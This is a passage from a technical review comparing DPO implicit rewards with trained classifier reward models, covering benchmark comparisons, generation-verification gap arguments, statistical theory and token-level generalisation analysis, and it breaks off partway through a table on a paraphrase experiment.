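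Part of the difference comes from style. After training on HH-RLHF, StackExchange or Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward favoured elaborate answers less than the classifier did, which helped it on hard comparisons but hurt it on easy ones. After training on Nectar, the pattern reversed. The normal comparisons are the best evidence because both answers have the same style. On these, the implicit reward scored 1.6 to 8.8 points higher than the classifier across all four training datasets.

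The implicit reward is sensitive to individual tokens, which may help it find bugs in RewardBench's near-identical programs. This sensitivity could also explain its lead on chat, where two short answers can differ by a single word. Its lead was at most 3.1 points on RM-Bench's code, where the programs are separate attempts that can differ throughout. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### How far to trust the RM-Bench comparison

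Ivison and colleagues trained the DPO models and the classifiers on the same data and from the same starting model, but on different schedules. They trained the DPO models for three epochs and the classifiers for one, and the classifiers' initial learning rate was twenty times higher. They tuned the DPO settings in pilot experiments but took the classifiers' schedule from earlier work.

One epoch may have been too few. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 classifiers for one to three epochs in *RewardBench 2*, and eight of the eighteen best were trained for two. But a second epoch made almost no difference to the classifier in Lin and colleagues' search, so the number of epochs may not explain the whole gap.

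The comparison also used only one model of each kind per dataset, so the variation between random seeds is unknown. The chat results, which account for most of the lead, come from 183 prompts. (A table in the paper gives 129, but the published accuracies only fit 183.) The classifiers were also weak. The one trained on Chatbot Arena was barely better than guessing, and all four scored at least 10 points below the best classifier on the benchmark. The result is good evidence that an implicit reward can beat a classifier trained on the same pairs, but weaker evidence that it would beat a well-tuned one.

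### RMGAP: matching an answer to a request

*RMGAP*, from May 2026, tests whether a reward model can adapt to what a user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers that differ in style, such as formality, length and technical detail, and language models wrote a separate prompt to suit each answer. For example, a terse, formal answer should win when the prompt asks for a definition of armed robbery for a legal document, but a chatty one should win when it asks for an explanation to give to teenagers at a safety workshop.

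The benchmark has two measures of accuracy. Pairwise accuracy is ordinary ranking accuracy, which compares the right answer with each of the other three. Best-of-N accuracy (N = 4 here) requires the right answer to score higher than all three, so random guessing gives 25%. A reward model that ranks the right answer second gets two of the three pairwise comparisons right but scores zero on best-of-N.

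| Model | Type | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 68.0 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Classifier | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | Implicit | 54.5 | 29.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Classifier | 50.0 | 25.2 |

The Skywork classifier and the Tulu DPO model were trained on different preference data. To measure how much this can matter, Malik and colleagues trained classifiers from the same Llama 3.1 8B model on two mixtures, one compiled for Tulu 3 and one for an earlier Skywork model. The classifier trained on the Tulu mixture scored 75.4% on spotting factual errors, and the one trained on the Skywork mixture scored 62.5%. On recognising answers that stay on topic, the Skywork mixture did better, with 92.3% to the Tulu mixture's 76.2%. Since both of these models were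 classifiers, the differences of 13 and 16 points come from the data and the settings that worked best with each mixture.

The range of classifier scores on *RMGAP* supports the same conclusion. RM-Mistral-7B scored no better than guessing and below both DPO models, although it beat every DPO model on RewardBench.

The two Tulu 3 models make a fairer comparison because they share an underlying model. The classifier led by 7.3 points on pairwise accuracy and 8.2 on best-of-N, and *RMGAP* reports that the classifier's rankings also changed less when the prompt was rephrased. This is the best evidence for classifiers in any of these benchmarks, but the paper doesn't establish that the two models were trained on the same pairs.

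### Implicit rewards in recent rankings

In 2024, Lambert and colleagues noted that more DPO models than classifiers were publicly available, but by the following year DPO models had disappeared from the top of the rankings. In RewardBench 2, which uses mostly new prompts written by people, the reward model must pick one correct answer from four, except in a separate test of tied answers. None of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list is an implicit DPO reward. Six are language models prompted to act as judges, and the rest are dedicated reward models, led by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B with 84.1%.

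Their own experiments do use DPO, as a starting point for classifiers. The best classifier built on Tulu 3 8B scored 68.7% when starting from the model after DPO and 68.2% when starting from the model before it, so DPO training added little that a new linear head could use.

Two of the 24 configurations in *RMGAP* are implicit rewards, both from models dating from 2023 or 2024. Their rarity is not evidence that newer implicit rewards would score badly. Developers release DPO models to write answers, and evaluators who want to use one to rank answers also need its reference model, which the developers may not have identified.

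### Which comparisons hold the training data fixed?

| Comparison | Same training pairs? | Same underlying model? | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall ranking | No | No | Classifiers |
| RM-Bench, overall ranking | No | No | Classifiers |
| RM-Bench, Tulu 2.5 models | Yes | Yes | Implicit reward, by 2.0 to 5.3 points |
| RMGAP, Skywork V2 and Tulu 3 DPO | No | Yes, with different fine-tuning | Classifier, by 12.6 points |
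| RMGAP, the two Tulu 3 models | Not stated | Yes | Classifier, by 7.3 points |

Only the Tulu 2.5 comparison clearly holds the data fixed, and it is the only one that favours the implicit reward. Holding the data fixed matters a lot in RM-Bench. The best DPO model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, ranked fourteenth overall, behind 13 classifiers, even though the implicit reward won all four matched comparisons. The overall rankings can help someone choose a reward model to download, but they don't show which way of computing the score is better.

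The real conflict is therefore between the Tulu 2.5 comparison and Lin and colleagues' experiment, which reached opposite results even though both included HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena as training sets. Lin and colleagues' finding is better supported as a general result because they used several base models, seeds and test sets. But their test labels record which answer people or GPT-4 preferred overall, whereas most of RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can identify the correct answer from two similar ones. The implicit reward may well be worse than the classifier at predicting general preferences but better at catching a small factual error in an otherwise good chat answer.

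## Is the implicit reward worse because generating is harder than checking?

One explanation for the implicit reward's lower accuracy is that DPO has to learn to write good answers, while a classifier only has to recognise them. Checking an answer is often easier than writing one, which computer scientists call a generation-verification gap. For example, most people can check a completed sudoku grid in a minute or two, but solving the puzzle takes much longer.

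An implicit reward can rank answers almost perfectly even if its policy never writes a correct one, so the difficulty of generating correct answers doesn't by itself make the implicit reward worse. That difficulty may still mean that the implicit reward needs more preference data, because it has to fit a more complicated function.

### Why the two routes ought to agree

Lin and colleagues briefly mention the explanation as a conjecture from a 2024 paper by Dong and colleagues. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for it in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They first prove that, under ideal conditions, there should be no difference to explain.

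They compare RLHF and DPO as two routes from preference pairs to a policy. By their Theorem 2.2, both routes end at the same policy under three conditions:

- The classifier and the policy's log-probabilities can express exactly the same set of reward functions.
- Every stage of training finds its true optimum.
- There is no reference model. A bonus for keeping the policy's answers varied replaces the usual penalty.

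Theorem 2.3 includes the reference model again, but it also requires that the network can represent the best-fitting policies among all possible policies, both with and without the reference model.

Neither theorem requires a large dataset, because maximum likelihood gives the same best fit however the model is parameterised. Suppose 75 of 100 annotators prefer the blotting answer to the scrubbing answer. A classifier fits these choices best with a score difference of log 3, or about 1.1, and DPO fits them best when its implicit rewards differ by the same amount. Training a reward model first can't add information. The reward model learns only from the pairs, so its labels for new answers contain no new human judgements.

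However, the theorems do not rule out a difference on unfamiliar answers. They only guarantee that both methods have the same set of best fits, and a large network can fit its training pairs almost perfectly in many ways. Training a classifier and training with DPO could produce different fits from that set, which might rank new answers differently.

### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the two routes give the same result in practice. They used Pythia, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. The classifier and the DPO policy started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same preference pairs.

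They also kept the loss the same. For the second stage of RLHF, they replaced PPO with one round of iterative DPO, using the summaries that the classifier ranked best and worst out of 25 for each prompt. The table's results come from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and show the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones.

| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
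|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO, one epoch | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two epochs | 52.2 | Not reported |
| One iterative round, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| One iterative round, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

For the smaller model, an iterative round improved the DPO policy by 9.6 points, compared with 2.5 for a second epoch of ordinary DPO. The iterative round used no new human judgements, so the classifier had apparently learned something from the pairs that the DPO policy had not.

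Those figures measure policies, but Swamy and colleagues also compared the rewards directly. They trained a classifier, an ordinary implicit reward and a third reward that sums the policy's log-probabilities without a reference model. On held-out pairs, the classifier did best and the ordinary implicit reward did worst. This suggests that building the score from token probabilities causes part of the gap, and that the reference model widens it.

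This doesn't conflict with the Tulu 2.5 results on RM-Bench, because Swamy and colleagues left the reference model out of training as well as scoring.

They then used each reward to pick the best of N summaries written by the fine-tuned model or the DPO policy. As N grew, the rewards that were more accurate on held-out pairs yielded better summaries. The classifier's advantage on new summaries could therefore come from its better fit in distribution. That can't fully explain Lin and colleagues' result, where the classifier led on average only out of distribution.

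### The argument at its strongest

Swamy and colleagues first tested two other explanations for the policy's improvement. Nearly tripling the training data with additional prompts barely raised the win rate, which suggests that the improvement didn't come simply from extra samples making optimisation easier. The iterative round still helped when all the preference pairs came from one model, so classifiers making better use of varied data is unlikely to be the full explanation either. These tests don't rule out either factor completely.

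Their preferred explanation is that a good reward is usually a simpler function than a good policy. For example, a model might only need to check that a summary covers the main event and makes nothing up in order to judge it, whereas writing one requires choosing every word so that the whole text meets those standards. The summarisation experiments give this some support, because a classifier much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger classifier did no better.

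If the classifier and the policy can express the same number of functions, standard statistical arguments predict that both need equally many examples, even if one has a simpler target. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. Deep learning research considerably supports this assumption, but there is no agreed explanation for why it would hold.

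The argument also has to explain why an implicit reward can't simply learn the easy function. Its score comes from next-token probabilities, and the ideal probability of a token depends on what is likely to follow it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* gives the exact target. Let $q(y_k)$ be the value that the ideal policy assigns to the token at position $k$. For the last token, $q$ is the reward of the completed answer. For every earlier token,

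$$q(y_k) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(e^{q(s)/\beta}\right)$$

where the average runs over the tokens $s$ that the reference model might write next.

Suppose an answer that begins with "Blot" can continue with cold water, for a reward of 2, or hot water, for a reward of 0, and let $\beta = 1$. If the reference model continues with cold water half the time, DPO's ideal value for "Blot" is $\log(0.5e^2 + 0.5) = 1.43$. If it does so only one time in ten, the ideal value falls by about two thirds, to $\log(0.1e^2 + 0.9) = 0.49$. The classifier's task is the same in both cases because the completed answers have the same rewards.

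Swamy and colleagues point out that it is easy to compute a policy's reward by adding up its log-probabilities, but finding the best policy for a given reward requires reinforcement learning. An implicit reward is therefore as hard to learn as the policy it comes from, even though it looks like an ordinary score.

### Tests that shrink the gap

If this explanation is right, the classifier's advantage should disappear on tasks where checking is no easier than generating. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks.

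In one experiment, the policy had to summarise each post in just two words. Planning ahead hardly matters at that length, and a model that can score two-word summaries can almost choose one. GPT-4o supplied the preference labels. An iterative round with a classifier improved the DPO policy's win rate by about one point at most.

In the other, they kept the normal summary length but changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which roughly measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference. A perfect judge would need the reference text for each prompt, and a model that had it could copy it out. The iterative round produced no improvement, although another epoch of ordinary DPO helped slightly.

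Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. A two-word summary gives an implicit reward far fewer tokens over which to accumulate errors, whatever causes those errors. In the ROUGE-L task, the classifier had to predict overlap with a text that wasn't in its input, so it may have been too inaccurate to improve the policy. Both tests also measure policies, so they don't show whether the classifier's lead in ranking accuracy disappeared.

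In a third experiment, the iterative method stayed about 10 to 12 points ahead of DPO as the preference dataset shrank. If the classifier's main advantage is that it needs less data, one might expect its lead to grow when data is scarce. Swamy and colleagues reply that the classifier may learn a more complicated reward as the data increases, while each of these rewards remains simpler than its matching policy. They expect the lead to vanish only with unlimited data. This is possible, but it makes the explanation hard to test, because either a steady lead or a growing one would fit it.

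*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, also supports this explanation. It reports that generating good answers is generally harder than telling good answers from bad ones, and that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit the data well. It attributes part of the difficulty to large vocabularies, in which most tokens are rare. Removing the log-softmax, the step that turns the output layer's raw scores into log-probabilities, made the implicit reward more effective.

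Limited capacity is unlikely to explain the gap in every experiment. In Razin and colleagues' chat experiments, both rewards fitted the training pairs almost perfectly, yet the classifier was clearly more accurate on held-out pairs. It is also unclear why removing the log-softmax helps. With the softmax, raising the probability of "Blot" lowers the combined probability of all other tokens, including "Dab". Removing it could help because the model no longer has to define a policy, or because it no longer penalises alternative wordings.

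### An implicit reward can check without being able to write

Razin and colleagues challenge the idea that an implicit reward has to learn to generate. They consider tasks where every answer is either right or wrong, and call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every right answer at least $\delta$ higher than every wrong answer to the same prompt. Such a model has perfect ranking accuracy on pairs of right and wrong answers.

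Their Theorem 1 shows that an implicit reward can be a verifier with margin $\delta$ even if its policy's chance of writing a right answer is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's. This is because the implicit reward depends only on how much each answer's probability has changed from the reference model's.

A policy with this property is easy to construct. Let $p$ be the reference model's chance of writing a right answer. Multiply the probability of every right answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leave the wrong ones alone, and divide everything by the new total, $Z = 1 - p + p\,e^{\delta/\beta}$. The division shifts all the implicit rewards by the same amount, so right answers score exactly $\delta$ higher than wrong ones. The policy's chance of writing a right answer is

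$$\frac{p\,e^{\delta/\beta}}{Z} \le p\,e^{\delta/\beta}$$

because $Z$ is at least 1.

With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model writes a right answer once in a billion attempts, the new policy does so about once in seven million. The new policy ranks every pair of right and wrong answers correctly, but it writes right answers too rarely to be used to solve the task.

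Razin and colleagues extend this to problems of increasing size. They call a policy an efficient generator if its chance of success falls no faster than a polynomial in the length of the prompt, so that a manageable number of attempts usually produces a right answer. A reference model whose chance halves with every extra prompt token is not an efficient generator, and it still wouldn't be one if that chance were multiplied by 148. By their Corollary 1, the implicit reward can nevertheless be a verifier with any fixed margin.

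The result depends heavily on the ratio of $\delta$ to $\beta$, because $e^{\delta/\beta}$ is also the minimum factor by which the odds of writing a right answer must grow. This follows because the probability of every right answer grows by at least that factor relative to every wrong one. Razin and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ in their chat experiments. At that value, a margin of 0.5 corresponds to a factor of $e^{50} \approx 5 \times 10^{21}$. A policy that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a right answer would have to end up writing one almost every time.

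This doesn't undermine the argument about ranking accuracy, which needs only the correct order. With $\beta = 0.01$ and a margin of 0.05, the factor is again $e^{0.05/0.01} \approx 148$. A reward model also has to rank only the answers it is given, not every possible string.

Another limit of the theorem is that it covers all probability distributions, including ones that no practical network could represent. To reproduce the policy constructed above token by token, a network would need to compute how likely each partial answer is to end up right, which can be very hard. On ordinary test pairs, the model may be able to avoid this by checking the whole answer and making the end-of-answer token less probable if it finds a mistake. This would lower the implicit reward of wrong answers even if the model couldn't plan a right one. It is unknown whether networks do anything like this, and finding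 out would require an experiment.

### The Hamiltonian cycle test

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of linked points that visits every point once and returns to the start. A proposed route is easy to check, since this only means confirming that each step follows an existing link and that no point is missing or repeated. No known method finds such routes efficiently in every network, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

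Razin and colleagues trained a classifier and an implicit reward from Pythia-1B on this task. Each prompt described a network with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The chosen answer listed the points in an order that formed such a cycle, and the rejected answer listed them in an order that didn't. They averaged the results over three seeds.

| | Classifier | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
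| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | Not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the classifier, even though its policy wrote no correct cycle for any training or test network. This is a counterexample to the claim that an implicit reward must learn to generate before it can check.

This is still one artificial task, and it probably suits the implicit reward. A wrong route often contains a step between two unconnected points, and the model can lower the probability of the token where that step occurs. An essay with a weak argument has no single token where the error occurs. The task also has no equivalent of paraphrase, because the names of the points are fixed.

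Results from ordinary tasks, however, support the same conclusion. If the difficulty of writing were the main cause of the gap, the implicit reward should do especially badly on mathematics and code, where correct answers are hard to produce. But in Razin and colleagues' experiments, after training on chat data, it roughly matched the classifier on RewardMATH and beat it on code. After training on RewardMATH, its accuracy on mathematics collapsed only when the solutions came from different writers.

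### What the reply leaves open

The two sides mean different things by "generate". Razin and colleagues count a model as able to generate if it writes correct answers reasonably often. Swamy and colleagues use "generator" for the policy that scores best after a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and that policy may rarely be correct. In the one-in-a-billion example, the improved policy is useless for solving problems, but its next-token probabilities could still be a complicated function to learn.

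Theorem 1 and the Hamiltonian cycle test therefore refute the claim that checking with an implicit reward requires the ability to write correct answers, but not the claim that an implicit reward needs more training pairs than a classifier does. Researchers could test the second claim by repeating the Hamiltonian cycle experiment with fewer and fewer pairs and seeing whether the implicit reward's accuracy falls sooner than the classifier's.

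The reply also concerns only ranking accuracy, whereas Swamy and colleagues set out to explain why policies trained with a separate reward model write better summaries. The Hamiltonian cycle policy is an extreme example of a policy that can rank answers accurately without being able to write correct ones. A generation-verification gap could therefore help explain differences between policies even if it has little effect on how accurately the two rewards rank answers.

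### How sample size and dimension affect the comparison

Several papers analyse when RLHF or DPO should do better in theory. Most of their results concern the quality of the final policy, and none of the results described here predicts which reward will rank unfamiliar answers better. They do show when a separate reward model has a statistical advantage.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study a simplified setting where the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features and the policy's log-probabilities depend on $d_P$ features. They measure how far each method's policy falls short of the best possible one. With $n$ preference pairs, and leaving out constants, logarithms and a term for the cost of staying near the reference model, the shortfalls are

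$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

The DPO term is larger when data is scarce but shrinks faster as data accumulates. The table shows this for $d_R = d_P = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Only the pattern is meaningful, because the constants are missing.

| Preference pairs | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
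| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The conditions favour RLHF when there are fewer preference pairs than features, which Nika and colleagues consider the usual situation for large language models. They also favour RLHF when the reward needs fewer features than the policy. This second case is more likely in tasks with many dependent steps, where a simple goal can require a complicated plan. The conditions favour DPO when data is plentiful and $\beta$ is fixed.

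Developers can also tune $\beta$ to the amount of data. With the best $\beta$, DPO's shortfall becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. This shrinks at the same rate as RLHF's shortfall, and the two then differ only in the number of features.

DPO has the advantage if no weighted sum of the reward features matches the true reward. In that case, RLHF has a constant error that more data can't remove, while DPO can reduce its error by adjusting $\beta$ as the data grows. This assumes that the policy features are rich enough to represent the best policy.

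### Sparse rewards

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows that DPO can need more data even when the reward model and the policy have the same number of features. In its example, an answer consists of two tokens, and only $k$ of $d$ features of the first token affect the reward. Reward model training can exploit this sparsity by searching for a solution with few non-zero weights. DPO's target for the first token also includes the expected value of the second token, which can make all $d$ weights non-zero.

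The paper measures the average squared error in the reward differences between training answers. A reward model restricted to $k$ non-zero weights has error of order $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as much data to reach the same error, if the omitted constants are similar.

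Realistic sparsity may give a smaller advantage. The paper cites a finding that an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. At that sparsity, the same calculation gives a ratio between 1.6 and 2.9 for a representation with 4,096 entries.

The proof also relies on a search over possible sets of features, which quickly becomes impractical. The paper includes a faster method with a weaker guarantee of order $\sqrt{k \log d/n}$. But once there are enough pairs for the lower bound on DPO to apply, that guarantee is no better than DPO's own, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for the faster method. Ordinary classifier training uses neither the search nor the faster method, so the theorem supports Swamy and colleagues' argument only if gradient descent finds sparse solutions without a constraint or penalty that favours them.

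### When a model can't represent the right function

The same paper considers what happens with unlimited data if the reward model, the policy or both are misspecified, meaning too limited to represent their ideal targets.

| What the models can represent | Which policy is better |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | Equal |
| The true reward but not the best policy | RLHF is at least as good |
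| The best policy but not the true reward | DPO is at least as good |
| Neither, but both models can express the same rewards | Equal |
| Neither, and one model can express more rewards than the other | Either |

Collecting new human comparisons of the policy's own answers can make DPO outperform RLHF when the policy and the reward model have the same limits, but RLHF keeps its advantage when only the policy is too limited.

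Experiments with GPT-2 Large agreed with the theory. RLHF did better than DPO when the reward model was perfect and the first half of the policy was frozen. DPO did better when the whole policy was trainable but only the head and last block of the reward model were.

The paper expects a policy to be more limited than a reward model of the same size, because the policy has to represent the value of every partial answer. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2026), if no policy the model can represent corresponds to the true reward, DPO training can reverse the order of some preferences, and the result can depend strongly on which pairs happen to be in the data. An implicit reward with that problem could rank new answers badly even with unlimited training data. It's unclear how often this happens in large models, which usually fit their training pairs easily.

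### The conditional-equivalence argument

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the reference model isn't too strongly biased towards rejected answers. For every preference pair, they require

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} > -\frac{r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)}{\beta}$$

This means the best RLHF policy must write the chosen answer more often than the rejected one. In the earlier two-answer example, the reference model gave blotting a probability of 0.2 and scrubbing 0.8, so the left side is −1.39. The reward difference was 1.1, so with $\beta = 1$ the right side is −1.1 and the condition fails. It holds for any $\beta$ below about 0.79.

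Yang and colleagues seem to overstate how much the two methods differ when the condition fails. They claim that the methods pursue different objectives, and that DPO can get stuck with a policy that still favours the rejected answer. But if 75% of annotators in the example prefer blotting, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives blotting a probability of 0.43, and the same policy is optimal for RLHF. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can also end with a policy that favours the rejected answer, as the correct compromise between reward and staying close to the reference model.

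They also argue that DPO's gradient becomes too weak for the policy to escape. In the example, the gradient weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.2 when the two answers become equally likely, so training slows but doesn't stop.

For policies, Yang and colleagues' condition favours neither plain method. It supports adding the constraint they propose, which forces the policy to prefer chosen answers. For rewards, violating the condition does not harm ranking. The policies they define as undesirable still favour the rejected answer, but less than the reference model does, so the implicit rewards rank the pair correctly, as in the two-answer example.

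## Why does the implicit reward depend on exact wording?

DPO raises and lowers the probabilities of particular tokens. Classifier training instead adjusts a linear head that computes the reward from hidden representations, which tend to be similar for answers with similar meanings. Razin and colleagues argue that this difference is why the implicit reward is unreliable when answers are reworded. When training makes one word more probable, it can make a synonym less probable, so a paraphrase of a good answer can lose reward.

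### How one training step changes other scores

Razin and colleagues first work out how much one training step on a single preference pair changes the reward of another answer. To simplify the algebra, they freeze the network that computes hidden representations, so the step changes only the classifier's linear head or the implicit model's output layer.

Let $\bar{y}$ be the unseen answer and $\bar{x}$ its prompt, which may also be new. For the classifier, the change in reward is

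$$\Delta r_{\text{classifier}}(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta\, w\; h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}} \cdot \big(h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w$ is the gradient weight, the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The score rises if the unseen answer's representation lines up better with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's. The words in the three answers affect the result only through these vectors. If the base model gives "Dab at the mark" almost the same vector as "Blot the stain", a step that raises the score of one raises the score of the other by almost as much.

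The implicit reward has one term for every token, so its formula compares each token of the unseen answer with each token of the training answers. Let $h_k$ be the hidden representation just before token $k$ of the unseen answer, and let $h^+_l$ and $h^-_l$ be the representations just before token $l$ of the chosen and rejected answers. For a small learning rate,

$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}(\bar{x},\bar{y}) \approx \eta\, w\, \beta^2 \left( \sum_{k,l} \rho^+_{k,l}\; h_k \cdot h^+_l \;-\; \sum_{k,l} \rho^-_{k,l}\; h_k \cdot h^-_l \right)$$

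The dot products measure similarity between contexts, much as in the classifier's formula. The new part is the coefficient $\rho$, which depends on the tokens themselves and lies between −2 and 2. For the chosen answer it is

$$\rho^+_{k,l} = \mathbb{1}\big(\bar{y}_k = y^+_l\big) - p^+_l(\bar{y}_k) - p_k(y^+_l) + \sum_t p_k(t)\, p^+_l(t)$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. $p_k(t)$ is the probability the model assigns to token $t$ at position $k$ of the unseen answer, and $p^+_l(t)$ is the same for position $l$ of the chosen answer. The last term measures how closely the model's predictions at the two positions agree. The rejected answer's coefficient has the same form.

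The chosen answer about the wine stain says "soak the shirt in cold water". Suppose the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.5, "cool" 0.3 and "warm" 0.2 at that point in the sentence, and makes the same predictions at the matching point of an unseen answer. The agreement term is then $0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$.

| Token in the unseen answer | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| cold | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.38 | 0.38 |
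| cool | 0 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.38 | −0.42 |
| purple (probability near 0) | 0 − 0 − 0.5 + 0.38 | −0.12 |

If the two contexts have similar representations, this term raises the reward of an answer that repeats "cold" and lowers the reward of one that uses "cool". It lowers "cool" more than "purple" because the probabilities at each position must sum to 1, and making "cold" more probable takes the most probability from the other words that fit best. If training instead lowers the probability of a rejected token, such as "hot" in "under hot water", some of the lost probability goes to "boiling", and a paraphrase of the bad advice gains reward.

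In slides about the paper, Razin and colleagues simplify this to two cases. The implicit reward changes much as the classifier's score does when the answers share tokens, but the two can move in opposite directions when the answers share no tokens. Real answers fall between these cases, because even a thorough paraphrase keeps words like "the" and "water", and the formula adds up positive and negative terms for every pair of positions.

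### What Theorem 2 proves

With one-token answers, most of the implicit reward's formula cancels. The chosen and rejected tokens now follow the same context, the prompt, so the terms that involve the unseen token's own probability appear in both sums with the same value. What remains is

$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}} \approx \eta\, w\, \beta^2\, \big(h_{\bar{x}} \cdot h_x\big) \Big( \mathbb{1}(\bar{y} = y^+) - \mathbb{1}(\bar{y} = y^-) - p(y^+) + p(y^-) \Big)$$

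where $p$ is the model's prediction after the test prompt. If $\bar{y}$ is neither the chosen nor the rejected token, the first two terms in the bracket are zero and the other two do not depend on $\bar{y}$. Every token outside the pair therefore gains or loses the same amount of reward, and the step can't separate a good unseen answer from a bad one.

Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues extends this from one step to a whole training run. It assumes that

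- the hidden representations stay fixed,
- every training answer is one token long,
- both reward models are able to rank all the training pairs correctly, and
- the learning rate is small enough for gradient descent to converge.

The test answers are also single tokens, and none of them appears as an answer in training. Under these conditions, both models eventually rank every training pair correctly, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training, whatever the hidden representations are.

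When the implicit reward is trained, the gradient changes only the output-layer rows of tokens that occur as training answers, so the rows for two unseen tokens keep their starting values. The implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, which come from those same starting values, so the two tokens' rewards stay equal. Every test pair is therefore a tie, which counts as half correct.

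Theorem 2 compares the classifier with the max-margin separator, the head that separates the chosen from the rejected training answers by the widest possible gap relative to the length of its weight vector. After enough training, the classifier correctly ranks every test pair that this separator ranks correctly. This conclusion relies on a 2018 result by Daniel Soudry and colleagues that gradient descent on separable data drives logistic regression towards the max-margin direction. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the separator will do well on unseen words, which depends on whether the base model gives words with similar meanings similar representations.

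### A toy case with four words

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only four words and has to say whether it agrees with a statement. In training, "yes" is the chosen answer and "no" is the rejected one. At test time, "certainly" should get a higher reward than "nope". The hidden representation after each answer has two entries, and the first tracks agreement.

The classifier's head starts at $(0, 0)$, and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient weight is 0.5 because the head initially gives both training vectors the same score. The difference between the vectors is $(1,0) - (-1,0) = (2,0)$, so one step moves the head to $0.1 \times 0.5 \times (2,0) = (0.1, 0)$.

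For the implicit reward, let the representation after the prompt be $(1,1)$, all four output rows start at $(0,0)$, and $\beta = 1$. Each word starts with probability 0.25. One step moves the row for "yes" to $(0.05, 0.05)$ and the row for "no" to $(-0.05, -0.05)$. Their raw scores become 0.1 and −0.1, and the scores for the other two words stay at zero.

| Word | Used in | Representation after the answer | Classifier score after one step | Implicit reward after one step |
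|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | Training | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| no | Training | (−1, 0) | −0.10 | −0.102 |
| certainly | Test | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.08 | −0.002 |
| nope | Test | (−0.7, 0.5) | −0.07 | −0.002 |

The classifier already ranks "certainly" above "nope", although neither word has appeared in training. The implicit reward is the same for both words, and more training doesn't separate them. Once the raw scores of "yes" and "no" have reached 5 and −5, the implicit rewards of "certainly" and "nope" are both about −3.6.

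The classifier succeeds only because of where the base model placed the new words. The max-margin separator here is $(0.5, 0)$, so only the first entry affects the ranking. If the base model had placed "certainly" at $(-0.9, 0.5)$, to the left of "nope", both the separator and the classifier would rank the test pair the wrong way round.

In this setting, the implicit reward generalises much better to new prompts than to new words. If the test answers are still "yes" and "no", one training step changes the gap between their implicit rewards by $2\eta w \beta^2\,(h_{\bar{x}} \cdot h_x)$, which is positive whenever the new prompt's representation points in roughly the same direction as the old one's. Razin and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Shawn Im and Yixuan Li that implicit rewards can generalise well to unseen prompts when the answers are the same as in training.

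### The Persona experiment

Razin and colleagues then tested the same kind of shift on real language models, without the theorem's restrictions. They used prompts from Persona, a 2022 dataset by Ethan Perez and colleagues. Each prompt asks a model whether it agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote a few fixed answers by hand and always labelled agreement as chosen and disagreement as rejected.

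| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original, used in training | A truthful reply is yes / sure | Considering the statement, I say no / never |
| | In my view, the answer is yes / sure | My judgement: no / never |
| Paraphrased, used only in testing | My response would be certainly / absolutely | I lean toward not really / nope |

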